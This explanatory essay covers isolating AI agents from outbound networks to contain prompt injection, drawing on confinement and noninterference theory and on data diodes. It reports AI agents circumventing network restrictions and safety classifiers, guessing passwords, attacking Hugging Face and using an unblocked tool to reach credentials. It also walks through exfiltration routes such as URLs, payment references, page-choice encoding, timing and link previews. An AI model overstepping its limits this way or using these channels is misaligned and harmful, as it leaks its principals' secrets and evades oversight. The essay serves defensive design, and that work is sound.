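# AI agents without outbound network access: processing untrusted data in isolation

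## AI agents, untrusted data and the reason to cut the network

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a command shell, files or a web browser. Companies use agents to sort email, write code and keep records, and much of that work involves reading text from outside the company, some of it written by attackers. One way to limit the damage attackers can do is to isolate the agent, so that it receives outside data but has no permitted way to send anything to outside systems, except for output that a person or a program checks first. An attacker can still mislead an isolated agent, but loses the usual way of getting private data out of it.

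### The agent loop

The language model in an agent only takes in and produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, opens files and sends messages for it. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of how it built its hosted agent service, separates the harness from the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent's code runs, and from the session, a log of everything that has happened so far.

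At each turn the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier steps and any tool results. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to search a folder. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

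Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent to match invoices to orders and draw up a list of payments, which a member of staff approves. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, and can look things up in the accounts ledger, which holds the company's orders, the suppliers' bank details and the prices the company pays each of them. By the time it has dealt with one invoice, its context contains the company's instructions, a supplier's email and several rows of the ledger, one after another, as text.

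### Why planted instructions work

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent's tools will retrieve, without ever typing into the agent's own prompt. The model may then follow those instructions as if its user had given them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) attributes this weakness to the agent's context, which mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them, whereas conventional software keeps code strictly separate from data.

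SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, which specifies in advance which part of a request is data, so that the database engine never executes that part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model only processes tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can talk into using its privileges for them, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

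Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around retrieved text and training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. The markers are weak because the model processes them as text like any other, so attackers can write content that gets past them, as *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats only the system prompt and the user's direct input as trustworthy. It counts web pages, email, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted data. That covers nearly everything the accounts agent reads, perhaps including the ledger, since an entry can contain a payment reference that a supplier chose.

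The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 8,648 successes in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. The success rate stayed roughly constant during the contest, which suggests that the contestants were not running out of ideas. Because contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an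 estimate of real-world rates.

Newer models do much better. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the chance that an attacker gets through within 15 tries at 2.0%, against 5.5% for the previous Opus model and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own measurements, and the low rates should be read with care. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the tries worked when the model ran without extra safeguards. Those roughly 45 successes fell in 13 scenarios, whereas about 27 would be expected if they were spread at random. The model is therefore weak in particular situations, and an attacker who finds one can probably exploit it again. With a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, attacks still succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic fairly points out that real attackers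 don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection with each try.

Some observers think prompt injection is close to solved, at least in some settings. Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models with those safeguards on, in a further test that Anthropic commissioned. He would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prevention is impossible in the general case, even though specific cases are getting much easier to block. More training does not reliably help either. Zorz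 (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, possibly because the collection repeated the same attack many times.

OpenAI's position is closer to Schneier's. *Lockdown Mode*, its current help page for a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, still calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem". Developers are also still paying people to find new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several developers, for injections against agents in production. A company that gives an agent access to its ledger should plan for a successful injection.

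### The lethal trifecta

The effect of a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The accounts agent has access to the ledger and the suppliers' emails, so it has all three properties if it can also send a message or fetch a web page.

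An attack on it would go like this:

1. An attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to look up what the company pays its other suppliers and pass the figures to an outside address.
2. The harness adds the invoice to the context. The model follows the instruction and requests the ledger rows, and the harness fetches them.
3. If the agent has outbound access, the model requests a message or a web address that carries the prices. The harness obliges, and the attacker has them. The list of payments looks normal and the member of staff approves it.
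4. If the agent has no outbound access, the model makes the same request and it fails, because no tool or connection exists to carry it out. The prices stay where they were.

The injection succeeds with or without outbound access, but exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it, requires that access. Blocking it prevents exfiltration however persuasive the planted text is. Willison values limits of this kind because they are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system to judge each case.

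Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually with the same remedy of blocking the route by which the data left. A later case, from September 2025, resembles the invoice example. A researcher showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a workplace documents product, gather a client list with revenue figures and leak it through its web search tool. The tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, and Willison suggested removing support for full addresses as a short-term fix.

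Removing either of the other two properties would also stop the theft. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party keep only that party's privileges. Under a strict application of this rule, the accounts agent would lose access to the ledger whenever it opened a supplier's email, so it could no longer match invoices to orders. Blocking untrusted content would leave it with no invoices. This agent can most easily do without outbound access, since everything it needs can be sent to it. Losing that access would hamper an agent that researches suppliers on the web much more.

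Cutting outbound access is harder than it sounds because many ordinary functions send data, including loading an image from a website or clicking a link. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, and displaying them could leak data.

A closed network does not protect the agent's results either. A planted instruction could still put the attacker's bank account on the list of payments, and the member of staff might approve it. OpenAI warns that even under its own setting, a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still cause an incorrect answer. In security terms, cutting the network protects confidentiality (secrets do not reach outsiders) but does much less for integrity (outsiders do not alter results or actions).

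### When the model itself looks for a way out

The attacker considered so far is an outsider. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* assumes that this attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, knows how the system works and adapts to its defences, but does not control the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules. A separate danger is a model that tries to get round its restrictions even when nobody has planted instructions, for instance because a restriction prevents it from finishing a task.

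There is some evidence that AI agents try to get around their restrictions. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it caught some attempts by the model to circumvent network restrictions and safety classifiers. An early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout. OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted the company to build a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one developer's result on its own test, so it is weak evidence that the problem is solved, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists stricter isolation among the measures the company took to secure the model's development.

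The two dangers place different demands on the boundary. The outsider needs a channel that ends somewhere he can see, and he has to write his instructions in advance, without watching the agent work. A model trying to get past a restriction is already inside the boundary. It can test the boundary, note what fails and try something else, and it can use any connection that helps with the task. A tool setting that stops the outsider may therefore not stop a capable model with a shell.

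In a November 2025 demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity, a planted instruction directed the model to a file of credentials that its file-reading tools were blocked from opening. The model got around the restriction by using another tool that it didn't cover. Willison has since remarked that frontier models are effective at finding ways through firewalls when they treat an instruction as coming from a credible source.

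### What "no network" covers

An agent runs in at least three places, and a company can isolate some and leave the others connected. Commands and code run in the sandbox. The agent loop, meaning the harness and any tools it operates directly, often runs on a different machine. The model itself usually runs in its provider's data centre.

When developers say an agent has no network, they often mean only that its sandbox has none. For example, the default sandbox in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing models, has networking turned off. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that this setting applies only to processes inside the container, the sealed compartment where commands run. The main program and the model provider keep their connections, custom tools may reach the internet, and the model can still use the web search tool.

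There are good reasons to run the agent loop outside the sandbox. Anthropic first ran everything in one container, so model-written code ran alongside the system's access credentials, and a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its environment. The company then moved the harness out and put the credentials where the sandbox could not reach them. For some tools, a proxy now fetches the credential and makes the external call at the model's request. This protects the credentials well, but the connected part of the system still acts on the model's requests, and a planted instruction can prompt those requests. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* rates isolation separately for tools, the host machine and the network, so a system with a closed network and an open search tool rates well on network isolation and badly on tool isolation.

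If the accounts department rents its model, the harness sends the whole context, including ledger rows, to the provider at every turn. The company has chosen to trust the provider, but the data still leaves its systems. If the company cannot accept that, it has to run a model on its own hardware. With a rented model, the accounts agent counts as isolated only if its sandbox has no network, its loop offers no tool that can reach outside, and its one remaining connection goes to the model provider.

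## Theory: what isolation can and cannot guarantee

Computer scientists studied this kind of isolation long before language models existed. Their results apply to AI agents because the results hold no matter how the isolated program behaves, whether it is faulty, malicious, or following instructions it read in a supplier's invoice.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program can harm him by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but wrong results are at least evidence of it, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

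In the accounts department, the company is the customer and the agent is the program. Even if the agent's developer is honest, a supplier who plants instructions in an invoice plays the role of the dishonest owner.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a shared file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the program's services, which its owner has to see.
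- Covert channels are things nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Later writers often use the term more widely, to include some storage channels.

The accounts agent could leak data through legitimate payments even if its sandbox had no network connection. Every supplier sees the amount, date and reference of its own payment. If the agent can write anything in the reference, it could include a rival's price, and the bank would deliver it.

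The simplest rule that prevents leaks is that a confined program never calls another program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. Under his weaker rule, a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. A confined agent therefore may not call a networked search tool that forwards whatever the model writes, because the tool is neither trusted nor confined. Lampson also required that a confined program retain no data from one run to the next. An agent that keeps notes between tasks violates this requirement, and a later run could leak the notes if it can send data out.

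He proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, where the customer decides what goes into them. He compared this to a purchase order, where the buyer works out the price from published rates and the seller can refuse the job. Similarly, the accounts department could have an ordinary program take the amount from the order, copy the reference from the invoice and pay on a fixed day. The agent would only decide whether the invoice matches the order.

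### Rules for secrecy and rules for trust

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard La Padula, of the research corporation MITRE, wrote access rules for military computers. They gave every file a level of secrecy and every user a clearance. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates their two rules. Under the simple security property, a user may read a file only if his clearance is at least as high as the file's level. Under the *-property (pronounced "star-property"), an untrusted program may read only at or below its current level and write only at or above it. Without the *-property, a malicious program could read a top secret file and copy the contents into an unclassified one. With both rules in force, information cannot move to a lower level of secrecy.

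Kenneth Biba worked out the equivalent for integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His levels reflect how much damage an unauthorised change could do, and how far the company or army trusts the people and programs making changes. He described his strict policy as the "dual" of the secrecy rules, and the inequalities do simply turn round:

| Policy | A program at level L may read an item if | It may change an item if |
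|---|---|---|
| Bell–La Padula, with levels of secrecy | the item's level is L or lower | the item's level is L or higher |
| Biba's strict policy, with levels of integrity | the item's level is L or higher | the item's level is L or lower |

The ledger is secret and trusted, and a supplier's email is neither. Bell–La Padula lets the accounts agent read both, as long as it then writes nothing anywhere less secret than the ledger. Biba's strict policy forbids the agent to open the email if it writes the list of payments.

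Biba recognised that his strict policy puts many items out of a program's reach, and he described looser ones. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted item it has read, and only a restart restores it. An agent that had opened the email could still write a draft, but could not change the official list. Biba disliked this policy in practice because a program can lose access to files it needs halfway through a job. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, provided that it checks what it reads. An AI agent's protection would then depend entirely on the model's ability to disregard planted instructions, which attackers have learned to defeat. The low-water mark suits agents much better, despite its awkwardness, and some recent designs track the origin of an agent's data in a similar way.

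Secrecy and integrity are only partly symmetric. *Access Control*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, points out that a program can't leak a secret without reading it, but can introduce bad data even if all the data it read was good. For example, an agent might miscopy an account number from a correct ledger with no attacker involved. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the program.

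### Noninterference

A system can follow its access rules exactly and still leak information. In Lampson's example, a program only reads a file, but reading locks the file, so an outsider who tries to write to it can tell whether the program has it open. By opening and closing the file, the program sends a message one bit at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, attributes the general difficulty to access rules describing a mechanism for enforcing security instead of security itself.

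In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security based on what an outsider can observe. One party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second sees. The test compares two runs of the system, one with the full history of everyone's actions and one with the secret side's actions deleted. The system is secure if the outsider sees the same thing in both runs, for every possible history.

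For an agent, the same idea is easier to use as a comparison between two secrets:

**O(x, s) = O(x, s′) for every x, s and s′**

Here x is the public input, which the outsider may know or have written, s and s′ are any two possible secrets, and O is everything the outsider can observe. Suppose two versions of a company's ledger differ only in the price it pays Supplier B, which is £40 a unit in one and £50 in the other. If Supplier A sends an invoice, noninterference requires that A receive the same payment, on the same day and with the same reference, in both cases.

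This guarantee is strong because it holds for every x, meaning every email a supplier could write, including planted instructions that nobody has invented yet. A model trained to resist attacks has seen only a sample of possible attacks. If nothing the agent does can reach the outsider, O is the same whatever the model writes, so the equation holds even if the injection succeeds completely.

Goguen and Meseguer considered deterministic machines, but a language model's output is usually partly random. For an agent, the equation should therefore require that each observation the outsider might make has the same probability under s and s′.

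Most useful systems also need an exception, because some output has to leave. Rushby's report covers policies that let information pass from the secret side to the public side only through a named intermediary, such as an official who declassifies documents. For an isolated agent, the output check is that intermediary. The theory can guarantee that nothing bypasses the check, but Rushby calls the question of what the intermediary should let through "a separate problem".

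### Why the integrity version fails

The integrity counterpart swaps the roles. Let t be the trusted input, u and u′ any two pieces of untrusted input, and R the result the company relies on:

**R(t, u) = R(t, u′) for every t, u and u′**

If this equation held, nothing an outsider wrote could alter the result, so invoices for £1,200 and £1,500 would lead to the same list of payments. An agent whose job is to read untrusted data must produce results that depend on that data, so the equation cannot hold for it, even in a sandbox.

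The equation also does not distinguish between kinds of influence. R changes when a supplier corrects a total, when a planted instruction swaps the bank account, and when someone sends a forged invoice with no hidden instructions. The company needs facts from elsewhere, such as whether the goods arrived, to tell the honest change from the others.

The accounts agent can satisfy the confidentiality equation only because its job doesn't require it to reveal confidential information. It can match invoices without telling suppliers anything about each other. If it had to answer suppliers' questions about the company's confidential stock levels, it would have to violate the confidentiality equation as well.

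A company can still protect part of the result. Suppose the agent only names the supplier, and an ordinary program looks up that supplier's bank account in the ledger. A planted instruction might make the agent name the wrong supplier, but as long as the agent can't alter the ledger, the money can only go to an account the company already pays.

### Measuring a leak in bits

When some output must reach outsiders, the company can limit how much information it carries. A message of b bits can take 2^b values, so an observer who sees one choice among N options can learn at most log₂ N bits, and learns exactly that much if the options are equally likely. The limit for n such choices is n × log₂ N bits.

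Suppose the secret is a price below £10,000, to the nearest penny. It has a million possible values, which makes about 20 bits. Supplier A could learn it in several ways if the agent cooperated:

| What the supplier observes | Options | Most it can carry | Payments needed for one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the company pays this week or next | 2 | 1 bit | 20 |
| The weekday of the payment | 5 | 2.3 bits | 9 |
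| A free reference of 18 letters or digits | 36^18 | 93 bits | 1, with room for three more prices |

Copying the reference from the invoice therefore prevents far more leakage than fixing the payment day. Sending nothing also counts as an option if the supplier would notice.

In normal operation the leak would usually be smaller than the limit. If the company pays 99% of invoices on time, a supplier learns very little from an on-time payment. But a hijacked agent might not follow the usual pattern, so it is safer to plan for the limit.

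A leak of only a few bits can still do harm. One bit can reveal whether the company is about to drop a supplier, and an attacker who plants an instruction can choose which fact that bit reveals. A tight limit on leaked bits protects a customer database or a long encryption key well, but does very little for a yes-or-no secret. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill could still carry "a few bits or tens of bits", and that preventing the leak entirely would take much more drastic measures.

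### Timing and shared hardware

Even an agent with no intended output to outsiders can leak information through how long it runs and how it uses the computer. In another of Lampson's examples, a program alternates between heavy calculation and reading from disk, and a second program on the same machine detects the changes in speed. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero, although the message may take a very long time to arrive.

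The solution is to make the program's use of the machine follow a fixed pattern, by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Lampson considered this straightforward in concept but possibly inefficient, and suggested limiting the capacity of the channel as a more efficient alternative. The inefficiency is hard to avoid because programs share hardware so that one can use what another leaves idle. Whenever a program speeds up for that reason, the change reveals something about the other program's activity. Removing the signal entirely would require giving each program its own machine, or a fixed share of one that no other program could use. Another idea is to give each program an artificial clock that advances only with its own work, but people outside could still time the program with their own clocks.

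An agent's total running time can also reveal information about what it reads, because its input affects how many times it goes round its loop. If suppliers can see to the minute when the company releases a payment during an eight-hour day, there are 480 possible times, which can carry up to 8.9 bits each day. If the company always releases payments at five o'clock, the timing carries no information, except on days when the agent fails to finish.

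These channels need a receiver as well as a sender. A supplier who can only send emails cannot measure the load on the company's processor, but an attacker who rents part of the same cloud server might be able to. The agent also has to produce the signal. This is harder for an attacker to arrange through a planted instruction than for a model that is itself trying to escape, though that model would also need a receiver outside. For most companies, shared hardware is a much smaller concern than a free-text field, unless the secrets are short and valuable.

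### The person who reads the answer

The agent's output goes to a member of staff who can send email, make phone calls and authorise payments. Under Lampson's rule about calling other programs, that person would have to be either confined or trusted. Confining accounts staff is not realistic, so they would have to be trusted.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an extreme version of this situation, in which an AI might become much more intelligent than people. They thought making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at a narrower proposal, the oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. After reviewing ways to control one, they judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

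One objection is that an oracle with no network access can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. It could slant an answer to get the reader to do something, such as give it more access. People might also come to depend on its answers and stop checking them.

This matters even if the isolated agent isn't very intelligent, because an attacker can write the persuasive text. Suppose a planted instruction makes the accounts agent add a note under the list of payments, saying that a supplier needs the current price list by Friday. A busy member of staff then sends the price list in an ordinary email. The sandbox has worked as designed, but confidential prices have still been disclosed. In the confidentiality equation, O therefore has to include any subsequent action by the reader that an outsider can see.

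Later work on oracles suggests two ways to weaken this channel. A low-bandwidth oracle can give only limited information, for example by picking from a short list of answers. If the accounts agent could only mark each invoice "pay", "hold" or "query", each mark would carry at most 1.6 bits and leave no room for an argument. But staff would lose the agent's explanations, which sometimes help them spot mistakes. A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read the answer. Its designers reward it only when nobody does, so manipulating a reader can't increase its reward. This addresses the model's own incentives, but would do little about a persuasive note that an attacker had planted in an invoice.

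### What a proof of isolation assumes

Nobody can check the noninterference equation against every possible history one at a time. Rushby's 1992 report gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the task to single steps. It treats two states of the system as equivalent if they look the same to the outsider. The system is secure if three conditions hold:

1. When the outsider does the same thing in two equivalent states, he gets the same output.
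2. When anyone takes the same action in two equivalent states, the resulting states are also equivalent.
3. When the secret side acts, the new state is equivalent to the old one.

Since each step preserves the outsider's view, a history of any length does too. For an isolated agent, these conditions apply to the harness and the sandbox, which are ordinary software. The proof holds whatever the model writes, so it doesn't depend on predicting what a language model will do with every possible email, which nobody can do.

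The proof depends on the software and hardware that enforce the rules. Rushby's 1986 note points out that Bell and La Padula's model relies on this assumption without stating it. According to Biba's report for MITRE, the enforcing part, known as a reference monitor, must check every access, be tamper-proof, and have been shown to apply the policy correctly. A sandbox whose settings the agent can edit is not tamper-proof.

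The designers must also include in O everything the outsider can see. If they leave out timing, the proof remains valid, but the system can still leak through timing. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, but he argued that a trustworthy system was still possible.

Labels can also be wrong. If someone files a confidential contract among the public documents, the rules will let it out. The *-property exempts trusted users and programs, so the proof does not protect against their mistakes. For the accounts agent, the trusted parties include the model provider, the harness and the staff member who approves the list.

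Finally, a proof about a design may not hold for the code that programmers write from it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that security properties tend to be lost when a design is turned into a program in the usual way, by adding detail step by step. A design might require the system to release payments at some time between four and five o'clock. A programmer could meet that requirement by releasing them as soon as the agent finishes within that hour, but the exact minute would then depend on the ledger.

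## Receiving data compared with requesting it

An isolated agent still needs data, and the way it gets that data can undo the isolation. In passive ingestion, the agent receives data without influencing what arrives or when. For example, a supplier who emails an invoice chooses what it contains and when to send it, and learns nothing about the recipient's ledger by sending it. In an active request, the agent starts or shapes a fetch, search or lookup that someone outside can observe. Even opening a web page is an active request, because the computer has to send a message before it receives the page, and that message can depend on secrets the agent has already read.

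### What a request reveals

Every web request contains an address, and the site that receives it commonly records it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the harmless example of a user in London who asks where to buy a car. ChatGPT offers a link containing "London", and the car site learns the user's city when he opens it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the hostile version, where an attacker persuades the model to request an address that contains private data, then reads the data in his own site's logs. The user may never notice, because ChatGPT can make such a request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

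Search terms can reveal at least as much, since the agent writes them freely. If the accounts agent searches for a supplier's name with the word "insolvency", the search company can tell that someone is worried about that supplier.

A request with fixed wording still reveals something by its timing. If the agent looks up the euro exchange rate only when it has a euro invoice to pay, the site that publishes the rate can count the company's euro invoices.

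Data can leak through a name lookup even when the connection that would follow is blocked. To connect to a site by name, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and the query may reach a server that the site's owner controls. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but forwards every name lookup is therefore not isolated.

Sometimes the harness makes a request that the model didn't initiate. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an assistant that automatically fetches previews of web links. The user asked only for a summary of a page, and a server acting as the attacker recorded any outbound request that carried private data. The researchers put that data in the model's context and gave the model almost no standing instructions, so the setup was easier to attack than a well-defended product. They ran the model locally, which keeps the context away from a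 model provider but doesn't stop the harness from sending requests.

### How much a choice can carry

If a company restricts the agent to a list of fixed addresses, the agent can't write data into them, but its choice of which ones to request can still carry information. Suppose the accounts agent may open any of 64 pages in an online trade catalogue to check current prices, and makes ten requests during a job. By the log₂ N bound, each request can carry up to 6 bits, so ten can carry up to 60. That is enough to send three prices from the ledger, at about 20 bits each.

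The 60-bit limit covers only the choice of pages. If the catalogue's owner can also tell at which of four moments each request left, the limit rises by 2 bits per request, to 80. If he knows how often the agent opened each page but not in what order, it falls to about 39 bits. A supplier who can see only the visits to one page learns at most a count from zero to ten, which gives 3.5 bits.

The company can lower the limit with a shorter list or fewer requests, but some leakage remains possible as long as the agent chooses which pages to request. A separate program could remove it by downloading all 64 pages every night and letting the agent read the copies. The catalogue's owner would then see the same 64 requests whatever the ledger contained. This wastes some bandwidth, and prices may be a day old.

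The general test is the one from noninterference: would an outsider see the same requests, at the same times, if the secrets were different?

### Seven ways of getting data in

The table runs from the most isolated method to the least.

| Method | Who sees the agent's request | Could an attacker see it? | How fresh the data is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed feed | Nobody, as the agent makes none | No | As recent as the sender's last message |
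| Collector on a fixed schedule | Nobody, as sites see only the collector's routine visits | He may see the visits, but they don't depend on the agent | Up to one interval old |
| Stored snapshot, searched locally | Only the company | Not from outside | As old as the snapshot |
| Cache held by a provider | The provider | Not normally, unless a missing page triggers a live fetch | As old as the provider's copy |
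| Known or public addresses only | The site | Yes, if his own pages are among them | Live, but without the newest pages |
| Allowlist of sites | Any listed site | Yes, if he can read what reaches one of them | Live |
| Open browsing | Any site the agent contacts | Yes, easily | Live, sometimes including pages behind a login |

For the agent, email is a pushed feed. The company's mail server accepts and acknowledges each message, whether or not an agent is running. But the sender decides what arrives. The agent can't ask for a missing page, and anyone who knows the address can send it untrusted data.

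A collector is a separate program with network access that gathers data and hands it to the agent. It might download exchange rates and suppliers' published price lists every hour. Its requests reveal which suppliers the company follows, but a person chooses that list and can decide beforehand whether it is sensitive. The collector reads the same untrusted pages as the agent and has a network connection, so it should hold no secrets.

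With a stored snapshot, the agent can choose what to read. The company could download a public register of businesses each month and let the agent search it inside the sandbox, where search terms can safely contain anything. A snapshot is at least as safe as a collector when judged only by the traffic outsiders see, but it ranks lower because a setup mistake would expose more. For instance, the search program might be set up to search the live web whenever it found no match.

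If a provider holds the stored copy, the agent's queries go to that provider rather than to the websites. This adds little exposure for a company that rents its model from the same provider, because the provider already receives the agent's context.

An agent restricted to known addresses can make live requests, so the calculation for the 64 pages applies, usually with a much longer list. A choice among a billion addresses could carry about 30 bits. An attacker would learn less in practice, because he sees only requests to sites he controls or can monitor.

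An allowlist usually restricts which sites an agent can contact but lets it choose the rest of the address. A hundred freely chosen letters and digits can carry about 517 bits, which is why an allowlist ranks below a list of exact addresses. The allowlist's safety depends on who can read what arrives at the permitted sites, so a site where anyone can open an account or publish pages may be a poor choice. The settings for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let a developer list permitted domains and restrict which HTTP methods (kinds of request) the agent may use. Allowing only requests that read pages would block ordinary uploads, but the agent could still send data in the addresses it requests.

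Open browsing has none of these limits. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, as the user would. Such an agent can submit forms as well as open pages, and the operators of every site it visits can see what it does there.

### When a passive feed becomes active

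If the accounts agent can leave a note telling the collector which supplier's website to read, the agent is actively requesting data through an intermediary. It still has no network connection, and the firewall's records show only the collector, but the agent now chooses which sites the collector visits. Making the collector wait until midnight hides when the agent made the request, but not which supplier it chose. Restricting the agent to a list of 64 suppliers limits each choice to 6 bits of information.

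An ordinary program could choose which websites the collector visits instead. It might choose the website of every supplier that sends an invoice, so that each visit depends only on something the supplier already knows. A rule to visit the website of every supplier newly added to the ledger would be worse, because the visits would reveal a confidential decision even if no AI was involved.

A person who looks things up at the agent's request also acts as a collector. He might refuse a strange request, but he is unlikely to notice that the order of ten ordinary requests encodes a price.

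The agent can also influence a collector by accident. If the collector downloads each file only after the agent has finished the previous one, the server that holds the files can measure how long the agent spent on each. To prevent this, the collector should download files on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent and store whatever the agent isn't ready to read.

Some collectors follow links in the pages they download, so an outsider can steer them by writing links into those pages. This doesn't reveal the agent's secrets, because the outsider learns only that the collector followed a link he wrote. But he might steer it towards the company's internal systems, so the collector needs its own limits on where it can connect.

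The agent's answer can cause a request too. Many chat programs fetch a preview of any link that someone posts. Willison (2024) explained that on Slack, a workplace chat service, a hijacked chatbot could post a link containing private data, which would leak when Slack fetched the preview, even if the chatbot had no web access. The security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out that programs posting to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages. The output check has to remove links or make them inactive before the answer reaches any software that might open them.

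### Data diodes

Software settings normally determine which way traffic can flow between a collector and an agent, and an administrator can get them wrong. A data diode enforces the direction physically. In a simple fibre-optic version, the sending side transmits light to the receiving side, and there is no path for light to travel back. *Unidirectional gateway* is a broader term for such hardware combined with software that copies databases and imitates servers. The *unidirectional gateway* entry from NIST, the American standards agency, quotes the agency's guide to industrial systems, which describes the hardware as "physically unable to send any information at all back to the source network".

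Ordinary internet connections don't work across a diode. Most web and email traffic uses a protocol called TCP. To open a TCP connection, the client sends a request, the server replies and the client confirms. The receiving computer then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that went missing. Across a diode, the server's reply can't reach the client, so the connection never opens. For this reason, according to Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, a vendor's page, plain diodes can only use protocols that don't set up a connection, such as UDP.

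The usual remedy is to put a proxy, or intermediary program, on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains how this works for industrial equipment:

1. The sender connects to a proxy on its own side. This proxy plays the part of the server, completes the opening exchange and acknowledges the data.
2. The data crosses the diode in a form that needs no reply, possibly with encryption and error correction.
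3. A proxy on the other side plays the part of the client and delivers the data to its destination. It does not pass any of the destination's replies back to the diode.

This arrangement also prevents an outside sender from using acknowledgements to time an isolated agent's work, because the sender receives them only from the first proxy.

The sender receives an acknowledgement even if the data is later lost on its way through the diode, and the receiving side can't ask for it again. Programs therefore send extra copies or use forward error correction, which adds enough information for the receiver to reconstruct missing pieces. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) measured losses over terabytes of transfers and found that sending more slowly sometimes made transfers less reliable. With suitable settings, several free programs worked reliably.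 One of them, pydiode, relies on extra copies. It was 46% slower than lidi but faster than UDPcast, both of which use error correction. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, so cheap parts could make the method affordable for many more companies.

The accounts department would point its diode inward to protect confidentiality, so that invoices could enter the agent's network but ledger data could not leave through the same link. A power station would more often point one outward to protect integrity, so that engineers could see its readings without being able to send it commands. Biba's integrity rules similarly reverse Bell and La Padula's confidentiality rules.

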